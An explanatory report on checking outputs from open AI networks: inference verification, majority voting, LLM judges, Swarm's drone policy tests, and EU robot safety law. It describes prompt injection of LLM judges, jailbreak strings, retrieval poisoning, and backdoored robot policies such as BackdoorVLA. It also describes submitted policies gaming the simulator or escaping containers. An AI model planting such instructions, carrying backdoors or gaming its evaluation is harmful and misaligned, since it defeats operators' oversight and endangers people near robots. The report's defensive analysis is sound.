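The probabilities that a model gives to its tokens reveal more about it than its text does. But four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues compared in March 2025 did not show them. Users who can see these probabilities still have to allow for rounding differences between machines.

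A zero-knowledge proof would let a user verify an answer without trusting a validator or having the model. Zhou and colleagues describe zkLLM, which can prove an answer from a model with up to 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes, but this is still too slow for a conversation. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorCommitments* that proofs for large models take minutes per question. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe the work required of the provider as prohibitive in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

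Baser and colleagues offer a much faster method. The provider commits to all the model's activations with short codes. The user's machine, which needs no graphics processor, then requests values from the layers that affect the answer most and checks them against the codes. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the user's check took 0.12% of that running time.

The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. The codes show that the provider has not changed its numbers since committing to them, but Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the codes don't show where the numbers came from. The chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which values the user's machine asks for. The method also needs a trusted party to set it up.

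| Method | Extra computing | What the user needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | About 1% for the contributor, and typically a twenty-fifth of the original work per answer checked | A trusted validator with the model | Needs separate checks on how the model chose its tokens |
| Duplicate answers | At least as much as the original answer | A second, unconnected contributor | Honest answers can differ |
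| Statistical tests | Many extra questions | A trusted copy of the model | Often misses compressed copies and occasional substitution |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Up to 15 minutes per proof for 13 billion parameters | Only the proof and a commitment to the model | Far too slow for conversation |
| TensorCommitments | 0.97% for the provider, 0.12% for the user | A trusted setup | Checks only selected values |

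Hardware attestation would add less than 7% overhead to most requests on Nvidia's Hopper processors, but the doubts about machines in strangers' hands also apply to it. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) proposes a protocol that also hides the user's question from the provider. TOPLOC doesn't offer this privacy, because the validator has to read both the question and the answer.

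For an open network that serves a published model, TOPLOC with random spot checks is the most practical of these methods. A user who doesn't trust the network's operator can also run an occasional statistical test, but should not treat a pass as proof.

### Correct answers that anyone can check

Even when a network runs the model it promised, that model can give a wrong answer, so users also need a way to check the answer itself, and the best way depends on the task.

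A program can check some answers. In mathematics, the user can ask for a proof written in a formal language, which a proof checker can verify line by line, regardless of who wrote it or with what model. But if the user translated the question wrongly into the formal language, the checker will approve a valid proof of a different statement.

For a program, the user can run tests. The user should write the tests, keep them from the provider, run the program in an isolated environment and accept it only if it passes all of them. Senghaas and colleagues used up to 15 tests for each programming problem. Suppose a program fails on a share $f$ of possible inputs, and the tests are drawn at random. The chance that 15 tests all miss the fault is

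$$(1-f)^{15}$$

A faulty program has a 21% chance of passing 15 random tests if it fails on one input in ten, and an 86% chance if it fails on one in a hundred. A 95% chance of finding the rarer fault would require about 300 tests. Random tests are even less likely to expose a backdoor. They also can't detect anything that doesn't change the output, such as the choice of software library in Blagoev and colleagues' attack.

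Where the tests run also matters. In INTELLECT-2, programs ran on the contributors' own machines. Jaghouar and colleagues describe a rule that reported rewards must fall within set limits, but a false claim of success would satisfy it. A network that pays for correct programs should repeat at least some of the tests on a machine the contributor doesn't control.

Mechanical checks can also reject good answers. Senghaas and colleagues found that a program for comparing mathematical results rejected a noticeable number of correct ones, so they had a language model review every answer the program rejected.

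Rechecking rejected answers can do more harm than good if most of them are wrong. Suppose a network collects 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and the program rejects all 40 wrong answers and 5 correct ones. A reviewer that is right 85% of the time would restore about four correct answers but let in six wrong ones. An operator should therefore measure the reviewer's mistakes on rejected answers before relying on it.

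### Comparing independent answers

Many questions, such as when an event happened or what the total on a scanned invoice is, have a definite answer but no program to check it. The user can send the question to several providers who can't see one another's answers, then convert the answers to the same format and accept the majority answer.

Suppose three providers are each wrong 10% of the time, and there is only one plausible wrong answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three are wrong:

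$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three providers always make the same mistakes, it is wrong 10% of the time, and paying for three answers is no better than paying for one. The middle rows of the table assume that some errors affect all three providers at once and the rest are independent.

| Share of each provider's errors that all three make together | Two given providers both wrong | Majority wrong | Wrong when all three agree |
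|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| One fifth | 2.7% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last column matters most in practice, because people tend to stop checking when all the answers agree. About one unanimous answer in 700 is wrong if errors are independent, but about one in 17 is wrong if half of the errors are shared.

An operator can estimate how much providers' errors overlap by sending them questions with known answers and counting how often two of them get the same question wrong. If each is wrong 10% of the time but both are wrong on 5% of the questions, a majority vote will help much less than it would if their errors were independent. The questions should resemble the real work, because models may share errors in one subject but not in another.

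An overlap is likely because providers in an open network often run the same published model, and compressed copies of it write text almost indistinguishable from the original's. Different models may have learned from the same web pages, including the same poisoned ones. Three providers may also belong to one person.

A hostile input can defeat models from several developers at once, even if those models rarely make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack on safety training in which researchers searched for strings of text that made openly published models comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on two closed models from OpenAI, in 86.6% of cases on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. These figures can't go in the table because both models are old and a failure to refuse is different from a factual mistake.

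The two kinds of checking therefore conflict. TOPLOC works best if every contributor runs exactly the same model, while a majority vote is most useful if they run different ones. A network can get some of the benefit of both by offering several unrelated models, using TOPLOC to verify that each contributor runs the one it claims to, and sending important questions to more than one model.

When a question has many possible wrong answers, providers who make independent mistakes will usually disagree, and the lack of a majority is a useful warning to the user. Looking for better evidence is then more sensible than asking more copies of the same model, which would only add votes for its usual mistake.

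### Answers that someone has to judge

Summaries, translations and advice have no single correct form, so neither a program nor a vote can check them well. Networks often use another language model to judge them. This model should have the original question, the relevant source material and written criteria, and it should list specific faults before giving a verdict.

*PRIME* (2026) measured how well language models check answers in mathematics and engineering, where it is easier to establish whether an answer is right. Five models, chosen to cover a range of abilities, judged between 70% and 85% of the answers correctly. There is no reason to assume that such models do better on questions of style or advice.

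The consequences depend on how many of the answers are right. Suppose 90% are, and the judge is equally reliable on right and wrong answers.

| Judge's accuracy | Answers rejected | Right answers among those rejected | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 79% | 4.5% |
| 85% | 22% | 61% | 1.9% |

Even the better judge rejects more right answers than wrong ones, so it would be a poor basis for confiscating a contributor's deposit. It still reduces the share of wrong answers from 10% to about 2%, which makes it useful if a rejected answer leads to a second attempt or a human review.

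Small differences between judges also matter when a network trains on their verdicts. In *PRIME*, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 24.8% on a set of tests before training. Training with the best of the five judges raised this to 47.1%, while a 4-billion-parameter judge raised it to 42.2% and a 32-billion-parameter judge to only 40.7%. Size was as poor a guide here as it was for Blagoev and colleagues' filters.

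Those accuracy figures come from tests in which nobody wrote the answers to influence the judge. In an open network, a contributor who wants approval writes the text that the judge reads, and can include instructions to the judge in it. The judge may follow them, because language models receive instructions and the material to be examined in the same stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Zhou and colleagues cite a test in which instructions hidden in outside content took control of an agent based on GPT-4 in 24% of cases. The agent was using tools rather than marking answers, but a judge has the same weakness. Planted text can also mislead a judge that looks up facts. In another study that they cite, planting five texts among millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

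An operator can test whether the judge approves bad answers by regularly giving it deliberately bad ones, including some that contain text arguing for approval. It can also use judges from different developers, though they may share weaknesses just as providers share errors. Keeping the judge's identity secret makes it harder for contributors to practise fooling it.

It often helps to leave less for the judge to assess. If a contributor submits a market report, for example, a program can recalculate the totals and several providers can look up the dates independently, so the judge only has to consider whether the conclusions follow. If the network's contributors also run the judge, TOPLOC can confirm that the promised model gave the verdict. Somebody outside the network still has to compare a sample of those verdicts with experts' judgements.

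## Testing robot controllers that strangers submit

A drone controller, which engineers call a policy, is a function that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Nobody reviews those commands before the motors carry them out, so most of the checking has to happen before anyone installs the policy. Swarm, which runs subnet 124 of Bittensor, pays strangers for policies that fly drones. It tests them in simulation and has built a drone, Langostino, to fly them outdoors.

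### How Swarm chooses a winner

Contributors train a policy on their own machines and submit it with its parameters frozen. Some train it by trial and error, some train it to imitate recorded flights, and others refine hand-written control rules. Validators fly each policy in a simulator, where its contributor can no longer intervene, and whoever submitted the best one receives the whole reward.

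According to Swarm, version 4 of the test gives the policy a depth image (a grid of 128 by 128 distances) and the drone's position, velocity and orientation 50 times a second. The policy responds with a direction, a speed and a turn. It has 60 seconds to reach and land on a platform. The flights take place in cities, villages, mountains, forests, warehouses and open terrain.

A program generates each map from a random seed. Each validator generates 1,000 seeds a week. Every policy flies each map once, with no retries, according to TAO Daily's *How SOTApilot Might be the Drone Benchmark Everyone’s Missing*. The score for a flight is

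$$\text{score} = 0.45 \times \text{success} + 0.45 \times \text{time} + 0.10 \times \text{safety}$$

The success score depends on whether the drone lands on the platform, the time score on how fast it finishes relative to the limit, and the safety score on how close it came to an obstacle. In an earlier account of the subnet, Swarm ranked success first and speed second. Success and speed now have equal weight, which can favour a reckless policy. Suppose a failed flight scores nothing and the time score falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the 60-second limit.

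| | Careful policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that end in a landing | 100% | 95% |
| Average time to land | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Safety score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average total score | 0.775 | 0.796 |

A newcomer must beat the champion by 0.015 in a preliminary test. The fast policy wins by 0.021, so a policy that fails on 50 of its 1,000 flights could replace one that never fails. Under the same assumptions, a perfect safety score is worth no more than landing 13 seconds sooner. A buyer should ask for the number of crashes and near misses as well as the ranking.

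Luck also affects the preliminary test, which has 200 flights according to TAO Daily's *SOTApilot (Swarm v4) Just Made Autonomous Drone Evaluation 60 Times Faster*. If individual flight scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average of 200 flights has a standard error of about 0.018, which is larger than the required margin. A newcomer exactly as good as the champion would then pass about one time in five. The full test of 1,000 flights would reduce the standard error to about 0.008.

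### What a repeatable score proves

Swarm's main argument for frozen policies is that anyone can repeat a flight. If the policy, the seed and the simulator are the same, the drone should follow the same path and earn the same score. Repeating the flight can expose a validator who reported a false score. It is also much less work than replaying a training step, because the policy doesn't have to learn.

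A matching result proves that this file earned this score on this map only if the record includes the simulator version. Swarm's simulator package corrects the numerical precision of turning commands, so the same policy might fly differently with an older version. Rounding differences between processors could matter too. Each of the 3,000 decisions in a full flight affects what the drone senses next, so a tiny difference early on could turn a near miss into a collision.

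The score is evidence only about conditions that the simulator includes. Swarm's description of the test doesn't mention wind or worn sensors, and its formula has no separate term for people. If the simulator treated a wall and a child as the same kind of obstacle, the policy would lose the same few points for passing close to either.

Nor does the score show how the contributor trained the policy, or whether it contains a backdoor.

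### The risk of running a submitted file

A submitted policy can endanger the validator's computer before it ever flies a drone. Swarm earlier promised that validators would run only an exported policy file and never a contributor's own code. The version 4 tools instead check a folder of source files and pack it into an archive for submission, and a validator that runs code from that folder is running a stranger's program.

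Swarm evaluates submissions in containers. A container restricts which files and other programs a program can see, but the program still shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. A flaw in that core or a careless setting can let the program escape the container. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system, which isolates the program more strongly but uses more memory and takes longer to start.

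Even a file that is supposed to hold only parameters can be dangerous, because Python's common "pickle" format can include instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. Validators can avoid this by accepting only a format that stores plain numbers and building the neural network themselves. Swarm has said contributors may submit policies that combine a neural network with hand-written planning code, and this restriction would exclude them.

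A validator's machine may hold the keys to its stake, other contributors' submissions and the seeds for future tests. Someone who submitted a malicious program that reached them could gain far more than the reward for flying well. The submitted policy should therefore run without access to the internet or the keys, with limits on time and memory, and start afresh for each flight.

The policy should also run separately from the simulator, exchanging only sensor readings and commands with it. If the two share memory, the policy may read the obstacles' locations directly or even change the drone's position. Its score could then be repeatable without measuring how well it flies.

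Konnex, another network, plans to collect instructions for robot arms in more restricted forms. According to Konnex's *SN1 · RoboArm Simulator*, users describe a task in words, and contributors submit either a script of actions or a policy packaged as WebAssembly, a format for code that can access only what the host program allows. The example task in the draft rules is to dice tomatoes and put them into a pan within 120 seconds, with no spills. Validators replay the submission in a simulated kitchen and measure success, time and safety.

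A script is easier to inspect than a neural network policy, because a validator can read each action and reject any that the rules forbid. The policy is more useful because it can respond if a tomato rolls away, which a fixed script can't do, but that ability also makes it harder to inspect.

### Learning the map generator

New seeds stop contributors from memorising maps, as long as no outsider can see the seeds before the flights. Swarm publishes the seeds for transparency, and TAO Daily reports that it does so only after the evaluation. If a validator released its seeds while still accepting policies for those maps, contributors could train on the exact maps used in the test.

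Even with secret seeds, a policy can overfit to the map generator. Contributors can install the simulator and train on as many maps as their computers can handle, so a policy may learn habits that work on every generated map but not elsewhere. Swarm's warehouses, for example, have 12-metre ceilings. A policy could learn that climbing to 10 metres is always safe indoors, and then hit the roof of a building that is 8 metres high. Testing it in more warehouses with the same ceiling height would not reveal the problem.

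TAO Daily's *Swarm's October Outlook* reports that in October 2025 Swarm replaced its single type of map with three to discourage such habits. Version 4 has six. More variety helps, but contributors know all six types and can train for each.

The operator could measure this overfitting by keeping one type of environment out of the public simulator, or by asking another team to write a second map generator. If a policy fails on 1% of familiar maps and 8% of withheld ones, 8% is the better estimate of its failure rate in a new place. However, outsiders cannot check the scores until the operator publishes the test, and it can't then serve as a secret test for later submissions.

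An average over several types of map can also hide a serious weakness. If a sixth of the maps are forests and a policy fails on 30% of those but nowhere else, it still succeeds on 95% of all flights. Someone who wants to search forests for missing people needs to know the success rate for forests alone, which is 70%.

### From the simulator to Langostino

All simulators simplify, and some simplifications make a test more realistic. Swarm's simulator used to draw objects up to 1,000 metres away, but it now limits the view to 30 metres, which TAO Daily describes as the real range of drone sensors. Together with other improvements, including leaving out colour images, this cut the time for 100 flights from about 25 hours to 25 minutes.

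Other simplifications make flying easier in the simulator than in reality. The policy receives the drone's exact position from the simulator, but a real drone without GPS has to estimate its position from its sensors, and the error can grow during the flight. A worn depth sensor might measure 2.2 metres to an obstacle that is 2 metres away. If the onboard computer takes 60 milliseconds to make a decision instead of the 20 the test allows, a drone flying at 5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres before it can react.

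The effect on the real failure rate depends on how often the drone meets conditions that the simulator leaves out. If they occur in a share $q$ of real flights, the overall failure rate is

$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{in}} + q\,p_{\text{out}}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the failure rate in conditions like those in the simulator and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in all others. Suppose a policy fails on 0.3% of flights in familiar conditions and 20% in unfamiliar ones. If one real flight in 20 involves unfamiliar conditions, the overall rate is about 1.3%, more than four times the simulated rate. More flights in the same simulator would give a more precise estimate of the 0.3% but no estimate of the 20%, which accounts for most of the failures.

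The public evidence from Langostino is too limited to fill this gap. On its first autonomous outdoor flight, in October 2025, the drone reached its waypoint by itself and a person then landed it. That was a reasonable first step for a prototype, but a policy succeeds in Swarm's own test only if it lands. TAO Daily reports neither the wind speed nor how many attempts the team made.

The drone also differs from the one in the current test. TAO Daily's *How Swarm (SN124) Puts Autonomous Flight on Real Hardware* (2026) lists two laser distance sensors and a GPS receiver among its parts, but no depth camera. A version 4 policy needs a depth image, so it could not fly the drone with those parts. The October flight is therefore evidence about an earlier kind of policy.

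The same article claims that Langostino "proves" that policies from an open competition can cross the gap between simulation and reality, but gives no measurements. A convincing test would fly the same policy many times over matching real and simulated courses and compare the failures. Langostino's safety program can override the policy at any moment, and TAO Daily's *Inside Subnet 124’s Langostino, the Real Future of Smart Autonomous Drones* (2025) mentions emergency behaviour for when the policy stops responding. These are sensible precautions, but a flight they rescue is not a success for the policy, so the test would also have to record every time the safety program or a person took over.

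Swarm acknowledged part of the problem in its first annual letter, which TAO Daily summarised in *Swarm Outlines 2025 Progress and 2026 Roadmap in Maiden Stakeholder Letter*. Swarm named the lack of continuous access to hardware as a key limitation, and planned to open a robotics laboratory in Andorra in 2026 and improve how real-world results affect scores and rewards. According to TAO Daily's later article, *Swarm Joins Andorra’s National Acceleration Program, To Expand Drone Intelligence Reach*, version 4 was still in development and the first contracted deployments had not begun.

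### What 1,000 clean flights show

Suppose a policy completes $n$ flights without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the flights are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

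The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Flights without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A single successful flight, such as one outdoor demonstration, is compatible with almost any failure rate. Even a policy that completes 1,000 flights without a failure could still have a failure rate of three in 1,000, which at 100 deliveries a day would mean about 110 failures a year. The flights in Swarm's test last at most a minute each, so 1,000 of them total less than 17 hours. A clean record over that time would still allow for one failure every five and a half hours of flight.

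A few failures raise the limit quickly. One failure in 1,000 flights gives an upper limit of about 0.47%, and five give about 1.05%. The limit is also higher for a buyer who cares about only one environment. If the 1,000 maps are evenly divided among six types, about 167 are warehouses, and no failures in those gives an upper limit of 1.8%.

Repeating a flight on the same seed adds no information, because the same policy should follow the same path. Ten validators using 1,000 seeds each, with no overlap, would provide 10,000 useful flights. In the real world, 1,000 flights on one calm afternoon sample only one day's weather, so they provide little evidence of how the drone copes with wind.

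The rule also assumes that somebody chose the policy before seeing the results. Suppose 20 contributors each submit a policy with a true failure rate of 0.3% per flight, and the policies' results are independent. Each policy has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a failure, but the chance that at least one of them does is 64%. If that policy wins, its perfect score is partly due to selection. An operator can correct for this by flying the winner on 1,000 new maps and estimating its failure rate from those results alone.

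More computing power can lower the limit. To support a claim of at most one failure per million simulated flights, a network needs three million simulated flights without a failure. At the speed TAO Daily reports, one validator would take about a year and five months to run them, and 100 validators would take about five days. Real flights take much longer to collect. If each takes ten minutes including preparation, one team needs more than four working weeks to fly 1,000.

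### Backdoors in robot models

Such a test uses random flights, but an attacker can choose when a hidden behaviour appears. Researchers have studied this danger mainly in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In 2024, *Robot Collapse* examined backdoors that reach robot arms through the supply chain, which is also how a stranger's controller would arrive.

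*BadVLA* (2025) introduced an attack on vision-language-action models in which normal performance and the hidden behaviour are separate training aims. According to *AttackVLA* (2025), existing attacks on these models could not make a robot carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. Making it do so is much harder than disrupting it, because it requires precise control over many steps.

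*AttackVLA* describes such an attack, called BackdoorVLA. It replaces the movements in some training examples with a sequence chosen by the attacker, and the trigger combines a cue in the image with a cue in the instruction. One training objective preserves ordinary performance, and another teaches the chosen sequence. The researchers applied the attack in simulation and on physical robots. They argue that a backdoor suits this purpose better than tampering with a normal model's inputs, because training can teach the robot new movements.

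These experiments are a reason to take backdoors in robot policies seriously, but they are not evidence that anyone has planted one in Swarm. Swarm's policies receive no written instructions, so the text half of BackdoorVLA's trigger could not be used there. The policies do receive images, however, and contributors control all of the training, which is more control than an attacker needs to poison a few examples.

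Networks that collect robot demonstrations from the public face this risk at an earlier stage. A demonstration records what the robot saw, what someone asked it to do and how it moved. An operator can replay the movements in a simulator and check whether they carry out the instruction. If the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf and the arm throws the cup, the operator can discard the recording. The check works only if the simulated scene is close enough to the original, and the operator has to prepare each scene.

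A backdoor may also outlast the policy that introduced it. Swarm lets anyone download the current champion, which is a good starting point for further training. If that champion contains a backdoor, its successors may inherit it, even if the people who train them are honest. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) studies backdoors designed to survive such training in vision-language-action models. Validators compare hashes to avoid testing the same model twice, but this detects only exact copies. A network should therefore record which earlier policy each new one started from, so that it can find the descendants of any policy that turns out to be compromised.

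### Why more flights may never reveal a trigger

Suppose a policy fails whenever it meets its trigger and never otherwise. If the trigger appears on one test map in 100,000, a test of 1,000 flights has about a 1% chance of finding it. If the map generator never produces the trigger, no number of test flights will find it.

The rule of three still holds here. After 1,000 flights without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate across randomly generated maps is 0.3%. That limit does not apply to flights in which someone has deliberately placed the trigger, where the failure rate is 100%.

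An attack can also make many drones fail together. If 200 drones each have an independent 0.3% chance of failure per flight, the operator will lose an average of 0.6 drones per round of flights, and rarely more than two or three. But if all 200 use the same policy and meet its trigger at the same time, they all fail. Swarm's winner-takes-all system could make this more likely, because it encourages every user to install the same champion.

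An operator who suspects a particular trigger can add it to the simulator and check whether the controller's behaviour changes. If the operator doesn't know what to look for, the search soon becomes impractical. Testing 10,000 candidate objects on 1,000 maps each would take ten million flights, or almost five years on one validator at the reported speed. If the trigger requires two of those objects together, there are about 50 million pairs to test.

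## Judging the evidence against robot safety standards

Before approving a robot, safety engineers list the ways it could hurt someone, decide how unlikely each must be, and collect evidence that the robot meets those limits. An open network's test results can be part of this evidence, but passing a large number of tests is not enough. Engineers also need to know how the robot works, what has changed since the tests and who is responsible for it.

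In a hypothetical warehouse, a robot arm moves parcels from a conveyor to pallets, and workers walk past it all day to fetch the full pallets. The arm's policy comes from an open network that runs a competition like Swarm's, and the warehouse installs the new winning policy every week.

### From a list of hazards to a responsible manufacturer

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They define what the robot is for, where it will work and how people might misuse it, then list what could go wrong. A robot arm, for example, could hit a worker, crush a hand against a pallet, drop a heavy parcel or start moving during maintenance. For each hazard, they estimate how bad the injury could be and how likely it is.

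They then reduce the risks in a fixed order. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires manufacturers first to remove hazards or minimise risks through the design, then to add protective measures, and finally to inform users of any remaining risks. In the warehouse, a weaker motor would soften any collision, a fence would keep people away from the arm, and a warning sign would help only if workers noticed and obeyed it.

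Some protective measures, such as a scanner that stops a robot arm when somebody comes too close, depend on a control system. These are called safety functions, and engineers set a required reliability for each one according to the risk it reduces.

Somebody outside the design team then assesses the evidence. For the riskiest products, European law requires this to be a notified body, which is a government-approved assessor. Companies also sell help to prepare for these assessments. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* that the chip maker Nvidia runs an accredited inspection laboratory that prepares robot makers for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. Nvidia also sells hardware for these robots, so the outside certificate is stronger evidence than the laboratory's opinion.

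Once the robot is in use, the manufacturer controls changes to it. Before each change, an engineer works out which hazards it affects, repeats the relevant tests and updates the documents.

The Machinery Regulation makes a named manufacturer responsible for the machine. The manufacturer must put its name and postal address on the machine, sign a declaration that the machine meets the requirements, and keep the technical documents for at least ten years. If the machine is dangerous, the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall it.

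The evidence needed in the warehouse depends on whether the policy performs a safety function. If the scanner stops the arm regardless of the policy's commands, engineers can focus on showing that the scanner and the stop are reliable. If the warehouse relies on the policy to detect and avoid people, the policy itself has to reach the required reliability.

### Five standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronics and software working correctly. It covers a system from the first hazard analysis to its removal from service, and it defines four safety integrity levels. Each higher level permits fewer dangerous failures, sets stricter rules for writing software and requires a more independent assessor, ranging from a separate person to a separate organisation. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at any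 level above the lowest.

ISO 13849-1 applies similar principles to machine controls, with five performance levels from a to e. The designer chooses the level by asking whether an injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. The warehouse arm could injure someone seriously, and workers pass it all day. The stop needs level d if they could usually step out of the way, and level e otherwise. The designer then has to show that the stop reaches this level, based on its structure, the lifetimes of its components and the share of faults that its self-tests detect.

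ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, not drones. Its first part applies to companies that make robots, and its second to those that build them into a complete installation. The 2025 edition sets out the required performance of individual safety functions more explicitly than the previous one, and it adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

UL 4600 covers autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The argument has to cover how developers collected training data and tested the parts that use machine learning. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles, but it requires an independent assessment and continued monitoring after release. If monitoring contradicts an assumption in the safety case, the developer has to revise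 the safety case.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives guidance on AI in functional safety but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects how often a safety function has to act. A policy that often swings the arm towards people is the second kind, because it makes the scanner stop the arm more often, and each stop is another chance for the scanner to fail. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn such guidance into requirements.

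### Three million hours without a failure

Performance level d allows a single safety function, such as the scanner and the stop it triggers, fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A policy that performs its task well can still far exceed this limit. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. If only one in 10,000 of those mistakes were dangerous, a robot making 10,000 movements every 24 hours would still have about 417 dangerous failures per million hours.

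If the failure rate stays constant, the rule of three works for hours as well as flights. To support a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours with 95% confidence, a test has to last about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one machine running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
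| a | 100 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| b | 10 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| c | 3 | 1 million | 114 years |
| d | 1 | 3 million | 342 years |
| e | 0.1 | 30 million | 3,420 years |

A hundred machines could complete the test for level d in about three and a half years. One dangerous failure during the test would raise the total required to about 4.7 million hours.

Simulation is faster. At the speed TAO Daily reports for Swarm's current test, one validator simulates at most four hours of flight per hour. At that maximum rate, simulating three million hours would take one validator about 86 years, or 1,000 validators about a month. The result would still cover only the conditions in the simulator.

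Because nobody can wait 342 years, the standards also rely on evidence about the design. Suppose the scanner's signal reaches the arm's brakes through two separate channels, and either one can stop the arm. Each channel fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, or 3.8 times per million hours, which is too often even for level c. A self-test every $\tau = 24$ hours finds any broken channel and shuts down the robot. A share $c$ of the failures, say 2%, disables both channels at once, for example through a shared power supply. If $\lambda$ is the rate at which each channel fails dangerously, the rate at which the robot loses both channels is approximately

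$$\lambda_{\text{both}} \approx \lambda^2 \tau + c\lambda$$

The first term, for a second channel that fails before the next self-test, is less than 0.001 per million hours. The second term, for failures that affect both channels at once, is 0.076. The total is less than a tenth of the limit for level d. The calculations in ISO 13849-1 are more cautious because real self-tests miss some faults, but the reasoning is the same. A component maker can measure a failure rate of 3.8 per million hours by running 1,000 units for a few months, and engineers can then calculate from that a much lower rate for the whole system.

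This calculation would not work for a learned policy. Two copies of the same policy make the same mistakes, so $c$ is 100% and the second copy adds no protection. Two policies from different contributors may also share mistakes if they were trained in the same simulator. There is also no wear rate to measure, because software fails when it meets a situation it handles wrongly, rather than by wearing out.

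For ordinary software, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 address this problem by requiring programmers to write down what each part must do, other people to review the code, and testers to check it against each requirement. But a neural network has no lines of code where a reviewer could find a rule for avoiding people, and the contributor who trained it may not know whether such a rule exists.

### European law in December 2026

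The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, so machines that go on sale in the European Union in December 2026 still have to comply with the Directive. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked for the Regulation's cybersecurity rules to start later, on 11 December 2027, because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. In *Joint industry position cybersecurity ai related provisions*, industry groups also asked to delay the assessment rules for AI by at least 24 months. The European Union left the Regulation's starting date unchanged when it amended the law in July 2026.

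The new law covers machines that learn, and the risk assessment it requires must include hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour changes in the way its manufacturer intended. A learning machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. Heute's *Mähroboter* gives the example of a robot mower, which must not start mowing the pavement as well. If software carries out a safety function in such a machine, the machine must record data on the software's safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure they remain available for a year.

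Other requirements matter for any policy from strangers. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to that software. Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks by third parties. A manufacturer that installs an anonymous contributor's policy would find it hard to argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen a backdoor.

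The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. If a manufacturer builds such a system into a machine, the notified body has to assess only that system, not the whole machine. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a policy with frozen parameters counts.

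Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that even a model with fixed parameters may count as self-evolving if it adapts its behaviour to new inputs. The law firm Gowling WLG goes further in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) and expects any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions to need certification by a notified body. Intertek sells testing, so it benefits from the broad reading. But a manufacturer that assumes a fixed model is exempt could find that its robot lacks a compulsory certificate, so it is sensible to ask a notified body before selling the robot.

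If a machine's category is not on the law's special list, the manufacturer can assess it without a notified body. The warehouse arm could be assessed this way if the policy is only used to move parcels. The parts that protect people may still be on the list. For instance, protective devices that detect people need assessment by a notified body unless the manufacturer follows recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

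### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, postponed these rules until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also changed how they apply to machinery. The European Commission now has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

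The requirements the Commission must carry over include rules on risk management, logs, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents, as well as the AI Act's rules on training data, which cover the data's origin. A network whose contributors train privately would find it very hard to document where its training data came from.

These requirements won't apply to every policy. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) make high-risk status depend on whether a system is relevant to safety and needs a third-party assessment. The Omnibus adds that a system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so automating a task is not enough. A policy that only moves parcels would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though it moves a heavy arm near people.

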